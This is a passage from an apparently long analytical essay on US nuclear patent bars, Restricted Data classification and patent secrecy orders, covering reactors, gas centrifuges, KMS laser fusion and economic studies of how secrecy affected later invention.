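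Applying for a patent during the war disclosed nothing to the public either. The Patent Office stored the Manhattan Project's applications without examining them. For the most sensitive inventions, only the head of a patent group and one chosen assistant could prepare the papers, and only a few senior officials reviewed them. The government thus sought patents on a huge scale while keeping the inventions secret.

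Congress barred patents on these inventions partly to keep them secret, which is the reverse of the claim that refusing patents causes secrecy. Newman and Miller explain that an ordinary patent on a device for producing fissionable material would have made every relevant detail public. Some opponents of the bar vaguely suggested permanently secret patents instead, but Newman and Miller thought this absurd because secret patents would cause chaos as soon as somebody sued over one.

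The legal category of Restricted Data did much more than the patent bar to keep nuclear weapons secret. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the Act, in December 1945, favoured the free circulation of basic science. Early in 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had penetrated atomic projects in the United States and Canada. McMahon's committee then changed the title of the section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", as the House Committee on Government Operations recounts. In the final text, Restricted Data covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", and data on producing fissionable material and using it for power.

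Ordinary classification requires an official to decide to restrict a piece of information, but Restricted Data was secret automatically, and people came to call it "born classified". In August 1948 the Commission opened up mathematics, instruments and most research in physics and biology, but not work on fission, weapons or the heaviest elements.

Two disputes over publication involved people who had no interest in a patent. In 1945 and 1946, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project, wrote a book about atomic energy from public sources to show that scientific secrecy was futile. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), Groves insisted that they remove the section on bomb design, and they agreed in July 1946, just before the Atomic Energy Act became law.

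In March 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Its lawyers argued that even a private person's original work could be Restricted Data from the start. The government did not accuse the writer of using classified documents. In a final settlement in September 1980, it agreed not to prosecute anyone. In both disputes the authors were eager to publish, and the government's secrecy rules were the obstacle.

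Allowing patents again did not end the secrecy. In September 1945 the Manhattan Project applied for a patent on a way of measuring how badly a gas used in uranium enrichment had corroded nickel parts. Congress allowed patents on production methods of this kind again in 1954, but officials kept the application secret until 2003. The patent was issued in 2004, almost 59 years after the application.

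### The 25 sealed applications

Between November 1944 and December 1946, the Patent Office gave serial numbers to 25 applications for Manhattan Project inventions without taking the papers into its files. Bush's wartime research office kept the papers in individually sealed packages and later passed them to the Atomic Energy Commission. In September 1950, Commission officials carried the packages by hand to the Patent Office, where staff opened them, examined the applications and added some legal papers. The staff then resealed the packages in front of witnesses and returned them.

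The Department of Energy, which had inherited the applications, reviewed their subject matter in 1979 and concluded that all 25 still contained Restricted Data, 17 of them at the "Secret" level. In June the packages went back to the Patent Office. The Commissioner of Patents, Donald Banner, compared their seals with one from 1950 to check for tampering, then had the packages opened. The department later gave up all 25 applications because it regarded the inventions as unpatentable under the 1954 Act, but their contents remained secret.

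Classification, rather than the patent bar, kept these inventions secret. If Congress had repealed the bar that year, the patents still could not have come out, because printing them would have disclosed Restricted Data. If the department had instead declassified the contents, anyone could have published them, even though nobody could have patented the inventions.

When classification rules allowed a patent to be issued, the bar sometimes affected only how lawyers described the invention. Wellerstein found a patent on a pressure-sensitive switch that the government applied for in January 1946 and received in 1967. The patent describes the switch as suitable for any bomb dropped from the air and omits its history, although the drawings match hardware from the first atomic bombs. The lawyers could not describe the switch as useful only in atomic weapons, because the law would then have forbidden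 the patent.

### Reporting to the government

Inventors in the barred fields had to report to the Commission, so their descriptions could still reach government researchers, who might build on them. Weapons scientists in the government programme therefore lost much less information because of the bar than researchers in an open field would have.

This arrangement depended on inventors' cooperation. Newman and Miller warned that an inventor who did not want to report could pretend the invention was unfinished or claim not to have realised it mattered to atomic energy. They thought inventors would cooperate readily if the Commission dealt with reports quickly and paid fair awards. In practice the Commission seldom had to rely on goodwill alone, because the companies with access to Restricted Data worked for it under contracts that included its security rules. According to the House committee,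 all the Restricted Data created in the 1950s stayed under the Commission's control.

### What the silence told the Soviet Union

A rival can learn from secrecy itself. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, had discovered with a colleague that uranium sometimes splits without any outside cause. A referee advised against giving them a Stalin Prize because scientists abroad had shown no interest in the discovery. Early in 1942 Flyorov looked through the foreign journals. He found nothing on fission from the United States or Britain, and the leading physicists in the field, including Fermi, Szilard and Edward Teller, had stopped publishing.

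Flyorov concluded that the Americans had made the research secret. He wrote to Stalin, pointed to the silence and asked for a nuclear laboratory to reopen at once, because it was essential "not to lose any time in building the uranium bomb". That October another physicist, Igor Kurchatov, agreed to lead a Soviet bomb project. The House committee took the story from the historian David Holloway, who wrote that the American scientists had unwittingly alerted their Soviet counterparts.

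It is uncertain how much the letter sped up the Soviet project, since Moscow also had spies inside the American one, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist named on a Manhattan Project patent. Flyorov inferred from the silence that the Americans thought a bomb worth pursuing, but he could not learn from it how to make one.

Keeping the details secret may have been valuable. In 1940, American scientists withheld a measurement indicating that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* suggests that the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

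The people who enforced the secrecy also worried about giving something away. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, reviewed the Pennsylvania physicists' book in 1946. He warned that if the government asked them to delete particular passages, it would reveal which of their guesses were right. He recommended that the government make no comment on the manuscript, but Groves overruled him.

Patent secrecy created a similar problem. Outsiders who applied for patents on related subjects during the war received notice that their applications were now secret, from which they could infer that the government considered the subject important. Some people on the project feared that spies would file applications to find out which subjects were secret, but apparently none did. A patent bar in a public law reveals less, because everyone can read in advance which inventions it covers. A rival might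 still notice if researchers in a barred field suddenly stopped publishing.

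## Private firms in nuclear technology: reactors, centrifuges and laser fusion

Only the government could buy nuclear weapons, but companies could hope to profit from nuclear power by selling electricity. By the early 1950s American companies wanted to invest in it, so refusing patents could have weakened a commercial incentive. But the government also kept most of the technology secret and controlled the materials, and either restriction alone could have kept private investors out.

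### Reactors

The Department of Justice (1957) wrote that in 1946 "the overriding consideration was the need for close Government control". Uranium-fueled reactors also produce plutonium, which the 1946 Act banned private companies from producing, so a company with a good reactor design had almost no lawful way to build it.

Patent rules restricted work on reactors less than secrecy rules did. Inventors could patent power reactor improvements that fell outside the bar on patents, though the Atomic Energy Commission could open such a patent to other users in return for a royalty. But Restricted Data included data on nuclear power, and nobody could do unclassified work on developing a reactor until the Commission released those data.

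The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the field for Congress, held thirteen days of hearings on atomic power and private enterprise in the summer of 1953. By then companies were pressing for access to nuclear technology, especially reactors, according to the House Committee on Government Operations. Physics Today reported that July that the Atomic Energy Commission had drawn few serious complaints, apart from occasional criticism that vital information was buried in its classified files. This suggests that companies objected more to the secrecy than to the patent rules.

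The Commission's director of classification, J. G. Beckerley, told the hearings that reactor data were secret because reactors could make material for weapons and the military could use nuclear fuel for propulsion. He accepted that the Commission had to release at least as much as other countries had already published. He also wanted to say more about what a reactor core could do, without revealing how it did it.

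Oscar Ruebhausen, who chaired a New York bar association's committee on atomic energy, went much further. He proposed that atomic data should be public from the start unless they fell into narrow categories such as weapons. He thought secrecy was holding back an atomic energy industry, and he said the government did not restrict electronics, chemistry or aircraft in this way, although each mattered as much to national security.

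In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own and run reactors under licence, and to see Restricted Data in specified fields if they followed the Commission's security rules. At the same time, it narrowed the patent bar to weapons, so inventors could revive non-weapons patent applications that the 1946 Act had blocked.

Even so, a reactor patent was worth less than an ordinary one. The Commission could still make the owner license an important invention to others at a reasonable royalty, and no court could order such a licensee to stop. The government could claim inventions that came out of research it had paid for. Nobody could patent an invention already known within the government's own programme, even if it had been kept secret, and an inventor outside the programme had no way to check for this before spending money.

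In February 1957 Lawrence Parsegian, a professor of nuclear engineering at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, told the Joint Committee that classified reactor technology seemed to have produced relatively few patentable ideas. This surprised him, because he thought the field should have been a "happy hunting ground" for inventors. He blamed the shortage partly on secrecy and partly on Congress's exceptions to normal patent practice.

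Parsegian's testimony is the most direct support in the nuclear record for the claim that weak patent rights reduce invention, but it is only one engineer's impression. He gave no count of inventions and did not say how much he blamed each cause. He also could not easily have known about ideas that companies kept to themselves because they saw no prospect of a patent. His two causes also overlap, since he complained that inventors could not easily patent an idea while it was classified and were losing foreign patent rights because they could not make the necessary disclosures abroad.

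Theodore Kenyon, a patent lawyer, testified at the same hearings. He had a professional reason to blame the patent rules, but the testimony that the House committee reprinted is about secrecy. He said that scientists could communicate only under the Commission's controls and that outsiders did not dare to publish an original thought. He regretted that Congress had dropped a clause that would have declassified reactor secrets and other Restricted Data after three years unless officials found a specific reason to renew the classification.

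A panel that studied the peaceful uses of atomic energy for Congress had reached a similar view in 1956 and recommended removing all reactor technology from the Restricted Data category. The Commission's general manager, K. E. Fields, replied that the classification rules had not interfered with efforts to bring companies into the field. He was defending his own agency, but nobody had measured any harm from the rules.

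In 1954 Congress loosened the patent rules and the access rules in the same law, so counting reactor patents before and after that year would not separate the effects of the two changes. Comparing reactors with uranium enrichment is more useful. Enrichment turns natural uranium into reactor fuel or, if taken further, into material for weapons. Congress also restored patents for enrichment in 1954, but the government did not let private companies into the business.

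Abajian and Fishman reported in *Supplying enriched uranium* that by 1973 American utilities had 29 nuclear plants, with nearly 5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. Private companies were taking over most of the research on power reactors, but all the enriched uranium still came from three government plants. The patent rules had changed for both reactors and enrichment, but private industry had grown only in reactors, where the government let companies in.

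Cost is part of the explanation, since the three enrichment plants had cost about $2 billion. The comparison can't show how much companies would have invested in reactors without any patents. But it suggests that the law on materials and the secrecy rules, rather than the patent bar, kept private companies out of nuclear power before 1954.

### Gas centrifuges

In 1960 several American companies asked to work on the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The patent bar no longer applied to such machines, so it cannot explain what followed.

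The Commission did not want to refuse outright. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the United States wanted its own companies to compete in the world market for nuclear technology. But officials feared that centrifuges would let other countries make weapons material cheaply in small plants that were easy to hide.

The Commission's staff first suggested giving companies permits to see the government's secret data. In exchange, a company would hand over all the technical data it produced and license its inventions to the government for a royalty. The staff noticed that a company that did not want the government's data would escape these conditions. In November 1960 they therefore proposed applying the conditions to every company with classified centrifuge information, wherever the information came from.

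Some companies questioned the need for secrecy and the Commission's right to their data. The Commission went ahead, and its rule took effect in April 1961. The rule implied that a private company's own research on centrifuges would be secret from the moment the company produced it.

American secrecy would have achieved little if Europeans had continued to publish, so the United States asked the Netherlands, West Germany and Britain to classify their work. The Dutch and German programmes had been commercial and unclassified. Both countries wanted to make their own reactor fuel and stop depending on American supplies, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

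*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) describes the talks on classifying the centrifuge. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, doubted that the secret would hold but thought the attempt "worth trying". The West Germans worried that secret nuclear research would look like a weapons programme, and insisted that the talks stay confidential. Details then leaked to a trade publication, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* ran a front-page story. The effort to hide the centrifuge thus made its potential better known around the world. All four governments still agreed to classify the technology by early 1961.

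The agreement stopped publication. According to Abajian and Fishman, the last unclassified American report on centrifuge technology appeared in 1960. Few people in the United States could work on the subject. Burr cites a Commission study that found that 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information by late 1966, compared with 20,000 for the older method of enrichment.

The work continued, mostly under government contract. By 1964 the Commission's contractors were so far ahead of the private companies that the Commission's staff proposed cutting off the companies' access to government data.

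European companies, meanwhile, continued commercial development, even though the Dutch and the Germans had also classified their work. Physics Today's *DuBridge Discusses Science Budget, Support and Organization* reported in August 1970 that the Commission had limited development to a few firms while the Dutch, French and Germans pressed on. That year the Dutch and the Germans joined Britain in a partnership to build commercial plants, and by 1973 they had three pilot plants under construction. Evidently, companies could develop a secret technology for profit when their governments let them build and sell.

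The US government changed its policy in about 1971, giving seven companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, access to its enrichment secrets and permission to do their own research. By August 1973 no company had volunteered to build a plant. Abajian and Fishman blamed uncertainty about the economics and about future government decisions. They also said companies found it hard to plan because the Commission had still not declassified detailed costs. Abajian chaired one of the seven companies, so he had an interest in easier terms, but the complaint is plausible because an investor cannot judge a plant without knowing what it will cost to run.

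In this case, the restraint therefore came from classification and the permit system. They also had some of the effects of a patent bar, because no patent could be issued while the design stayed secret. The American companies faced the restrictions and the loss of patents together, so their behaviour cannot show how much the loss of patents mattered.

In 1964 Union Carbide, a Commission contractor, estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a centrifuge plant for weapons material, but only five if it had some knowledge of American developments. For a country with limited industry, the estimates were about nine and seven years. These figures suggest that withholding the information would delay a country by two or three years, though they are only a rough guide because they were forecasts by a company inside the programme.

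In the mid-1970s, about fifteen years after the agreement on secrecy, the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from the Dutch plant. His organisation later passed the technology to other countries, including Iran.

### Laser fusion

The Commission spent much of the 1960s trying to write a general rule for secret information that private companies had produced themselves. When it consulted the nuclear industry's trade association in 1964, companies complained that they would have to hand over a great deal of proprietary information, which in their experience the Commission had not always kept from their competitors. Lawyers at the Justice Department and the New York City bar association doubted that the law gave the Commission this power. The Commission put off a decision in January 1969 and never issued the rule.

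Later that year the Commission had to deal with KMS Industries, a Michigan company that wanted to develop fusion power by firing lasers at tiny pellets of fuel so that the atoms would fuse and release energy. Its scientific leader, Keith Brueckner, was a physics professor at the University of California who had advised the Commission and knew how hydrogen bombs worked. He had begun studying laser fusion under a Commission grant. His calculations for KMS suggested that a fairly small laser might work, but the idea had enough in common with weapons design to worry the government.

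KMS filed nine patent applications in November 1969, and the Commission promptly classified them. KMS could still do theoretical calculations. In February 1970 its representatives met the commissioners and offered to follow the government's security rules if they could do the research with private money. The Commission considered whether it could separate the reactor idea from any use in weapons. It also looked into who owned the inventions, because Brueckner had often worked for the Commission.

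The Commission eventually let KMS go ahead. It replaced the abandoned rule with an older device, the no-fund contract, which gave a company no money but bound it to the security rules. Brueckner told Wellerstein in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (2008) that the Commission had been strict but fair and delayed the work by only a few months. He was recalling events almost forty years old, and Wellerstein notes that the letters from the time give a less friendly impression.

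KMS attracted private investment from the oil company Burmah and hired about 40 scientists. Brueckner turned away many others who wanted to join. By August 1972 KMS hoped to spend $50 million over the next four years, according to Physics Today's *AEC opens up on laser fusion implosion concept*. It then had no secure patent on its main ideas, and the Commission was contesting its applications.

The KMS case is good evidence that investors will sometimes fund research under heavy secrecy and with doubtful patent rights, but weaker evidence that they would do so under a patent bar. KMS's backers could hope that the government would declassify the inventions and then grant the patents. A permanent bar would have removed that hope, though being the first to sell a working fusion reactor might still have been very profitable.

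Government research expanded at the same time. The weapons laboratory at Livermore spent about $1 million a year on laser fusion from 1963 to 1970, and had $8.5 million for it in the 1972 budget year. Los Alamos went from nothing in early 1969 to $4.5 million. Brueckner believed that KMS had spurred the laboratories on, but their managers credited better lasers. Either way, classification did not stop the research or limit it to one organisation.

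Secrecy affected who could claim credit for the work. Commission officials and Livermore scientists began describing the central idea publicly in late 1971. Brueckner gave his own talk about it in April 1972, after the Commission relaxed its rules. He told Wellerstein he was upset that government scientists had been able to discuss things that the rules had kept out of his own papers.

In May 1974 KMS announced that it had detected neutrons it believed came from fusion (*KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion*, Physics Today, 1974). But the pellets were not behaving as the calculations predicted. Brueckner later said that the early estimate of the laser energy needed was too low by a factor of about a thousand. He left KMS in 1974, when it had become almost impossible to find new investors.

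The physics ended KMS's hopes of a quick route to fusion power. Classification had delayed the start and restricted what the company could publish. The patent bar mattered mainly after the experiments, when the patent office tried to use it to deny a patent on Brueckner's fuel pellet and lost in court in 1980. The office issued the patent in October 1981, more than eleven years after the application. Brueckner made no money from it because he had assigned his rights to KMS.

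### Does the risk of secrecy deter people from applying?

A patent application can set off government controls. KMS applied for a patent on the fuel pellet on 13 July 1970. The government imposed a secrecy order on 16 October and did not lift it until October 1974. The patent office showed such applications to the Commission, so filing one also notified the officials who could demand secrecy.

Brueckner recalled, however, that before he filed the first nine applications he had told the Commission's director of classification about his results, and that the director advised him to apply for patents to protect his position. Filing put the details into a form that officials could classify, but it was not how they first learned of the work. It would be if the inventor had no connections to the government.

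Whether the risk of a secrecy order should deter that inventor from applying for a patent depends on how likely an order is and how much the invention could earn without a patent. The coating from the earlier example is worth $25 million with a patent and $15 million as a trade secret. Suppose a secrecy order would cut its value to $5 million. With a one-in-four chance of an order, applying is worth $20 million on average, still more than the trade secret. If the chance is above one in two, the inventor does better to keep the coating a trade secret.

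In atomic energy, however, the law required an inventor who did not apply for a patent to report the invention. Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, describes a 1972 public notice under which anyone working on isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment, was to notify the Commission after demonstrating a process. If officials are just as likely to classify a report as an application, the inventor of the coating does better to apply. The invention is worth $5 million if classified by either route, but if it is not classified, it is worth $25 million with a patent and $15 million without one.

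The duty to report should therefore have removed most of the deterrent, at least for people who obeyed it. KMS was not deterred, and filed the fuel pellet application about eight months after the first nine, when it already knew the Commission had classified those nine.

KMS also had reason to file early, because an application would put a date on Brueckner's claim. Livermore scientists said that they had done detailed calculations on the same idea in 1961, and the law barred patents on anything already known within the government's programme. Brueckner said that he had not known of such work. Filing early could not protect him from older work that he had no right to read.

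The applications may eventually have reduced secrecy. Inverse reports that Brueckner's filings led the government to declassify the early Livermore work. Officials began to speak openly roughly two years after KMS filed, which fits that account. But foreign laboratories were also making progress, and a Soviet group was ahead in building the large lasers, so the Commission might have released the information soon anyway.

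KMS is a poor guide to how most inventors would behave. Brueckner had a security clearance and knew the commissioners, and his company needed the government's permission to do its experiments. An unknown inventor who could work in private would have had more to lose by applying. Any who kept quiet filed no patent application, so patent records can't show how many there were.

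## Statistical studies of inventions the US government ordered secret

Nuclear technology offers only a few companies to study, and none had a counterpart working under ordinary patent rules. Secrecy orders have covered thousands of inventions in other fields. In two studies, economists compared such inventions with similar ones that stayed public, and both studies found signs that later inventors built less on the secret work. But a secrecy order takes away more than a patent bar would, so a bar would have only part of this effect.

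### The wartime orders

In July 1940, as the United States prepared for war, Congress allowed the Patent Office to keep inventions secret for as long as national defence required. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, reconstructed the programme from government archives. Patent examiners forwarded applications that touched on defence to reviewers from four agencies. If any agency recommended secrecy, the Patent Office ordered the invention kept secret, and the inventor could not appeal the order. From 1941, an inventor who disclosed the invention anyway risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

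By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, or roughly one for every 25 applications filed during the war. Between 2005 and 2015 the rate was about one in 5,000. Wartime orders were far more common in some fields than in others. Among wartime applications that eventually became patents, 45 per cent in cryptography had received secrecy orders, as had 38 per cent in radar and 29 per cent in synthetic resins and rubber.

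Nearly all the remaining orders ended on the same day, 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 were left, most of them on nuclear energy. This mass cancellation makes the episode useful to economists because an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years and one filed in early 1945 for only a few months, for reasons that had little to do with the merits of either. An order added about two and a half years to the wait for a patent on an application filed in 1940, but made no measurable difference to the wait on one filed in 1945.

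Gross identified 8,475 of the applications that officials had ordered secret, about three quarters of the total, and 6,353 of these had become patents by 1979. He also found 13,131 patents that officials had reviewed for secrecy and let through. He needed this second group because officials had picked out the more important inventions. Patents that had been under secrecy orders later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same field and year, so comparing those two groups would make secrecy look beneficial. If a pattern appears among the secret patents but not among those reviewed and released, secrecy is the more likely cause.

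He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which the mass cancellation did not cover. His results come from radar, rubber and similar fields, so they are not direct evidence about atomic weapons, which Congress barred from patenting.

### The firms that left

Gross checked whether each firm filed any patents in a given field during five-year periods before and after the war. He then related this to the share of the firm's wartime applications in that field that officials had ordered secret. Every firm in the main comparison had patented in the field before 1940 and had received at least one order there. (His data also include some universities and individual inventors.)

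The table uses his estimates to compare two firms. Secrecy orders covered three quarters of the first firm's wartime applications in a field and one quarter of the second's. The table gives the extra fall, in percentage points, in the first firm's chance of filing any patent in that field after the war.

| Group of firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Without a wartime research contract | 20 | 19 | 13 |
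| With a wartime research contract | no clear fall | no clear fall | no clear fall |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | 34 | 32 | 20 |
| 20 or more patents before 1940 | no clear fall | no clear fall | no clear fall |

The contracts came from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. A firm with a contract had a customer that could use a secret invention and pay for the next one, while other firms had spent their own money on something they could not patent and often could not sell. This fits the nuclear record, in which contractors paid by the government carried on without patents of their own. But the estimates for contractors and large firms are too imprecise to rule out a modest fall.

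Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time. Patenting fell most among firms whose earlier patents were all in one field, which left them no other line of work to expand.

The effect lasted until 1960, which is surprising because most of the orders had ended in 1945. Gross suggests that once a firm had moved its staff and equipment to other work, moving them back would have been expensive. Congress also made secrecy orders a permanent part of peacetime law in 1951, so a firm that returned to radar still risked another one.

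### Less invention or less patenting?

A firm that disappears from the patent records may have stopped inventing in the field, or it may have continued and kept the results as trade secrets. When officials met in August 1945 to discuss ending the secrecy orders, several worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work and would slow technical progress. Trade groups raised similar objections in 2012, after the patent office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect economic security.

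Gross accepts that patent data cannot fully show whether firms did less research or switched to trade secrets, but he suspects they did less research. He cites work by Png indicating that large firms are more sensitive than small ones when choosing between patenting and secrecy. If firms had only switched to trade secrets, the large ones should have reacted most, but the small ones did.

The disappearance of small firms from the patent records after 1945 does not show that they had stopped inventing, because they may have switched to secrecy. Ganglmair and Reimers studied state trade secret laws and found that individual inventors and small firms shifted away from process patents the most. It is still plausible that small firms did less research after losing contracts and customers, especially those with one product line. Payroll or laboratory records would be needed to settle the question.

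Even if individual firms did less research, the fields they left may not have shrunk. Gross also compared whole classes of patents and found that those with the highest rates of secrecy orders grew quickly before, during and after the war, apart from a drop between 1946 and 1948. The orders might have caused the drop, or the end of wartime research spending might have. He draws no firm conclusion, because these fields were already growing faster than others and he had no good comparison group. But the comparison shows no sign that pushing some firms out stopped a technology that the government and other firms still wanted.

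### Products, words and later inventions

An order could also keep an invention off the market. To check for this, Gross searched the product catalogues of du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Of these, 45 came from patents under secrecy orders. None of the 45 was in the 1944 catalogue and one was in the 1946 edition, while about a tenth of the other terms appeared in each. By 1955 the gap had closed, with 13% of the secret terms (6 of 45) and 15% of the others (81 of 527) in the catalogue.

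If the secret terms had appeared at the same rate as the others, only about four would have been in the 1944 catalogue. Most of the missing terms came from other companies' patents, and du Pont's secret patents supplied just 13 terms, too few to test separately. The catalogues suggest that secret chemistry was slow to reach buyers, but they are not good evidence that du Pont held back its own inventions. They also don't show that customers went without, since another product may have done the same job.

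The orders seem to have kept information from the public. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles filed between 1940 and 1945, including "radar" and "penicillin". Before 1945, stems from secret patents were no more common than the others in the text of non-secret patents or in books scanned by Google. Their use jumped in 1945 and stayed higher for at least ten years. Stems from patents that officials had reviewed but released showed no such jump in books. However, secrecy orders were not the only barrier. The government also classified much of its own wartime research, and the end of the war made these subjects easier to write about for several reasons.

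Gross measured follow-on invention by counting later patents that cited the secret ones. He compared each secret patent with others of the same class and year, then checked whether the gap in citations depended on how long the secrecy could have lasted. It did among firms without research contracts. Relative to comparable patents, secret patents from 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than secret patents from 1940, which had been secret much longer. In a separate estimate, the 1945 patents received about 1.65 times as many citations as the 1940 ones.

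Longer secrecy made no detectable difference for contractors' patents. Contractors could ask permission to show a secret invention to other trusted firms, especially military suppliers, so their work may still have reached the people best placed to use it.

Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention. Later patents cited long-secret and briefly secret inventions at similar rates. Few people had built on the long-secret inventions for several years, but inventors had not forgotten them. Patent examiners added most of the citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related but does not prove that one inventor had read the other's patent.

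### Secrecy orders in the 1980s and 1990s

Gross had no citation records from before 1947, so he could not observe follow-on work while the wartime orders were in force. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, could observe such work for peacetime orders. They found 2,542 patents, filed between 1982 and 2000, that had been under secrecy orders the government later lifted, and kept 2,121 after removing those with foreign owners.

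Nobody can cite a patent that is still secret, so the researchers looked at citations to the earlier, public patents that secret ones built on. Suppose a secret radar patent builds on a public patent for an antenna. Other inventors can still cite the antenna patent. If secrecy slows that whole line of work, the antenna patent should receive fewer citations than a similar patent whose successors were public.

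They matched patents at both steps:

- They paired each secret patent with public patents of the same technology class and filing year. The examiners of these public patents had all handled at least one secret application.
- They then paired the earlier patents on which each group had built. These had to share a class, a filing year and an American or foreign owner, and to have received exactly the same number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order.

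In this period the patent office published patents only when it granted them, typically after about two years, so a short secrecy order concealed little that would otherwise have been public. The main comparison therefore uses only orders of at least three years. It covers 505 earlier patents with a secret successor and 1,244 without one.

While the order was in force, the first group received about 1.35 fewer citations each. De Rassenfosse and colleagues report this as a 41 per cent reduction, relative to the whole sample's average of 3.31 citations. Relative to the comparison group's average of 3.72, the reduction is 36 per cent. A statistical model designed for counts gives 29 per cent. The researchers also used software to identify follow-on inventions by the similarity of their patent text instead of by citations, and again found fewer.

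Lifting the orders did not restore the lost citations. In the five years after publication, the patents with a secret successor gained another 1.3 citations on average, while the comparison patents gained 2.5. Inventors apparently did not return in large numbers to lines of work that had slowed.

As in Gross's study, firms near a sensitive subject might have continued the work but stopped patenting it. The researchers therefore separated citations by defence contractors, who would know about secrecy orders, from citations by everyone else. Citations by contractors fell by 27 per cent of their average, and those by other organisations fell by 72 per cent of theirs. Citations also fell in technology classes where the government had issued no secrecy orders. Firms with no reason to fear an order had no special reason to hide their inventions, so these results are better evidence of a real decline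 in invention than Gross's comparison of small and large firms.

Another possible explanation is that the secret inventions belonged to lines of work that were already losing momentum. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison for secrecy orders that lasted less than a year and found no effect, as expected if secrecy is the cause. This result supports secrecy as the cause, but inventions kept secret for many years may be more purely military than those released within months, so fewer civilian firms would want to build on them. The study also leaves out inventions that were still secret when the researchers collected the data, which probably include the most sensitive ones.

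### What a secrecy order removes that a patent bar does not

Unlike a patent bar, a secrecy order not only withholds the patent but also forbids the inventor to disclose the invention, so the two studies measure the combined effect of losing patent rights and losing disclosure. They also cannot test whether refusing patents drives inventors into secrecy, because the government imposed the secrecy in every case.

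The firms in Gross's study had stronger reasons to leave a field than a patent bar would give them. In one case, National Cash Register risked losing its British rights to an invention unless it pursued an application there, which the American secrecy order forbade. Under a patent bar, a company could at least have sold the product in both countries. His figures for departing firms are therefore more likely to overstate than to understate the effect of a patent bar, at least where a firm can earn something from an unpatented invention.

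A bar on patents is harsher than a secrecy order in other respects. The wartime firms usually received their patents eventually, and the inventions in the later study were all patented once the orders were lifted. Under a bar, firms would never receive a patent, and those that chose secrecy could keep their methods hidden indefinitely. Firms would also know about the bar before spending any money, whereas many wartime applicants first learned that secrecy orders existed when they received one.

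### Studies in which mainly disclosure changed

Other researchers have studied changes that let people read patents more easily or sooner while leaving the owners' right to exclude others largely intact. Their results give some idea of how much of a secrecy order's effect comes from keeping the invention secret.

Before the Internet, an inventor who wanted to search the full collection of American patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or one of a few designated libraries. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the patent office then set out to open at least one in every state. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around 45 new patent libraries with those around 267 similar libraries that held other government documents. In the five years after a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 18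 per cent in their preferred estimate, and by 8 to 20 per cent in others. Patents granted to local inventors after the opening received no fewer citations on average than those granted before it.

The order in which patent libraries opened makes it unlikely that they opened where invention was about to increase anyway. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had one before San Francisco did, and some librarians told the researchers that one attraction of joining was the annual training session in Washington. Patenting showed no unusual rise before the openings, and there was no increase 50 to 100 miles away. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, reported that the benefit disappeared once the Internet arrived, as one would expect if access to the documents had caused it.

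The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 provides a second test. It required the patent office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change in a letter to the Senate, arguing that it would harm inventors and lead to fewer inventions.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that the Act brought publication forward by about a year and a half. They compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, which the European office had always published at 18 months. In the working paper, which used 316,563 pairs, they found that the American patents gained 14.7 per cent more citations over ten years and received their first ones at least 25 per cent sooner. These figures probably understate the value of earlier disclosure, because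 anyone who already read the European patents gained nothing from the Act.

The laureates' fear did not come true, at least among large companies. Listed firms in fields where the Act shortened delays the most raised their research spending afterwards, by about 4 per cent for each additional 16 months by which publication moved forward. Closely similar patents also became less alike, which suggests that firms were avoiding work that others had already done. Lück, Balsmeier and Seliger (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, also used the Act to show that disclosure reduces duplicated research. Secrecy therefore slows people who would have built on an invention but leads others to spend money inventing the same thing again.

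Baruffaldi and Simeth (2020), in *Patents and Knowledge Diffusion*, compared patents filed just before and just after the Act took effect and found that publishing a patent one year earlier increased its citations by 12 per cent. The new citations came largely from the same places and kinds of technology as before, and slightly more often from closely related fields. Citations in patents filed by specialist patent attorney firms grew about twice as much as other citations, so some of the increase may reflect better searching by professionals rather than inventors learning anything new.

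Besides changing disclosure, the Act let some patent owners claim royalties for use of an invention between publication and grant. Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024), in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value*, note that early publication also establishes sooner who was first, which makes an invention easier to profit from. Part of the rise in research spending may come from this extra security. The library study better isolates the effect of disclosure, because a new library in Honolulu did not change anyone's patent rights.

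### Do patents teach anyone anything?

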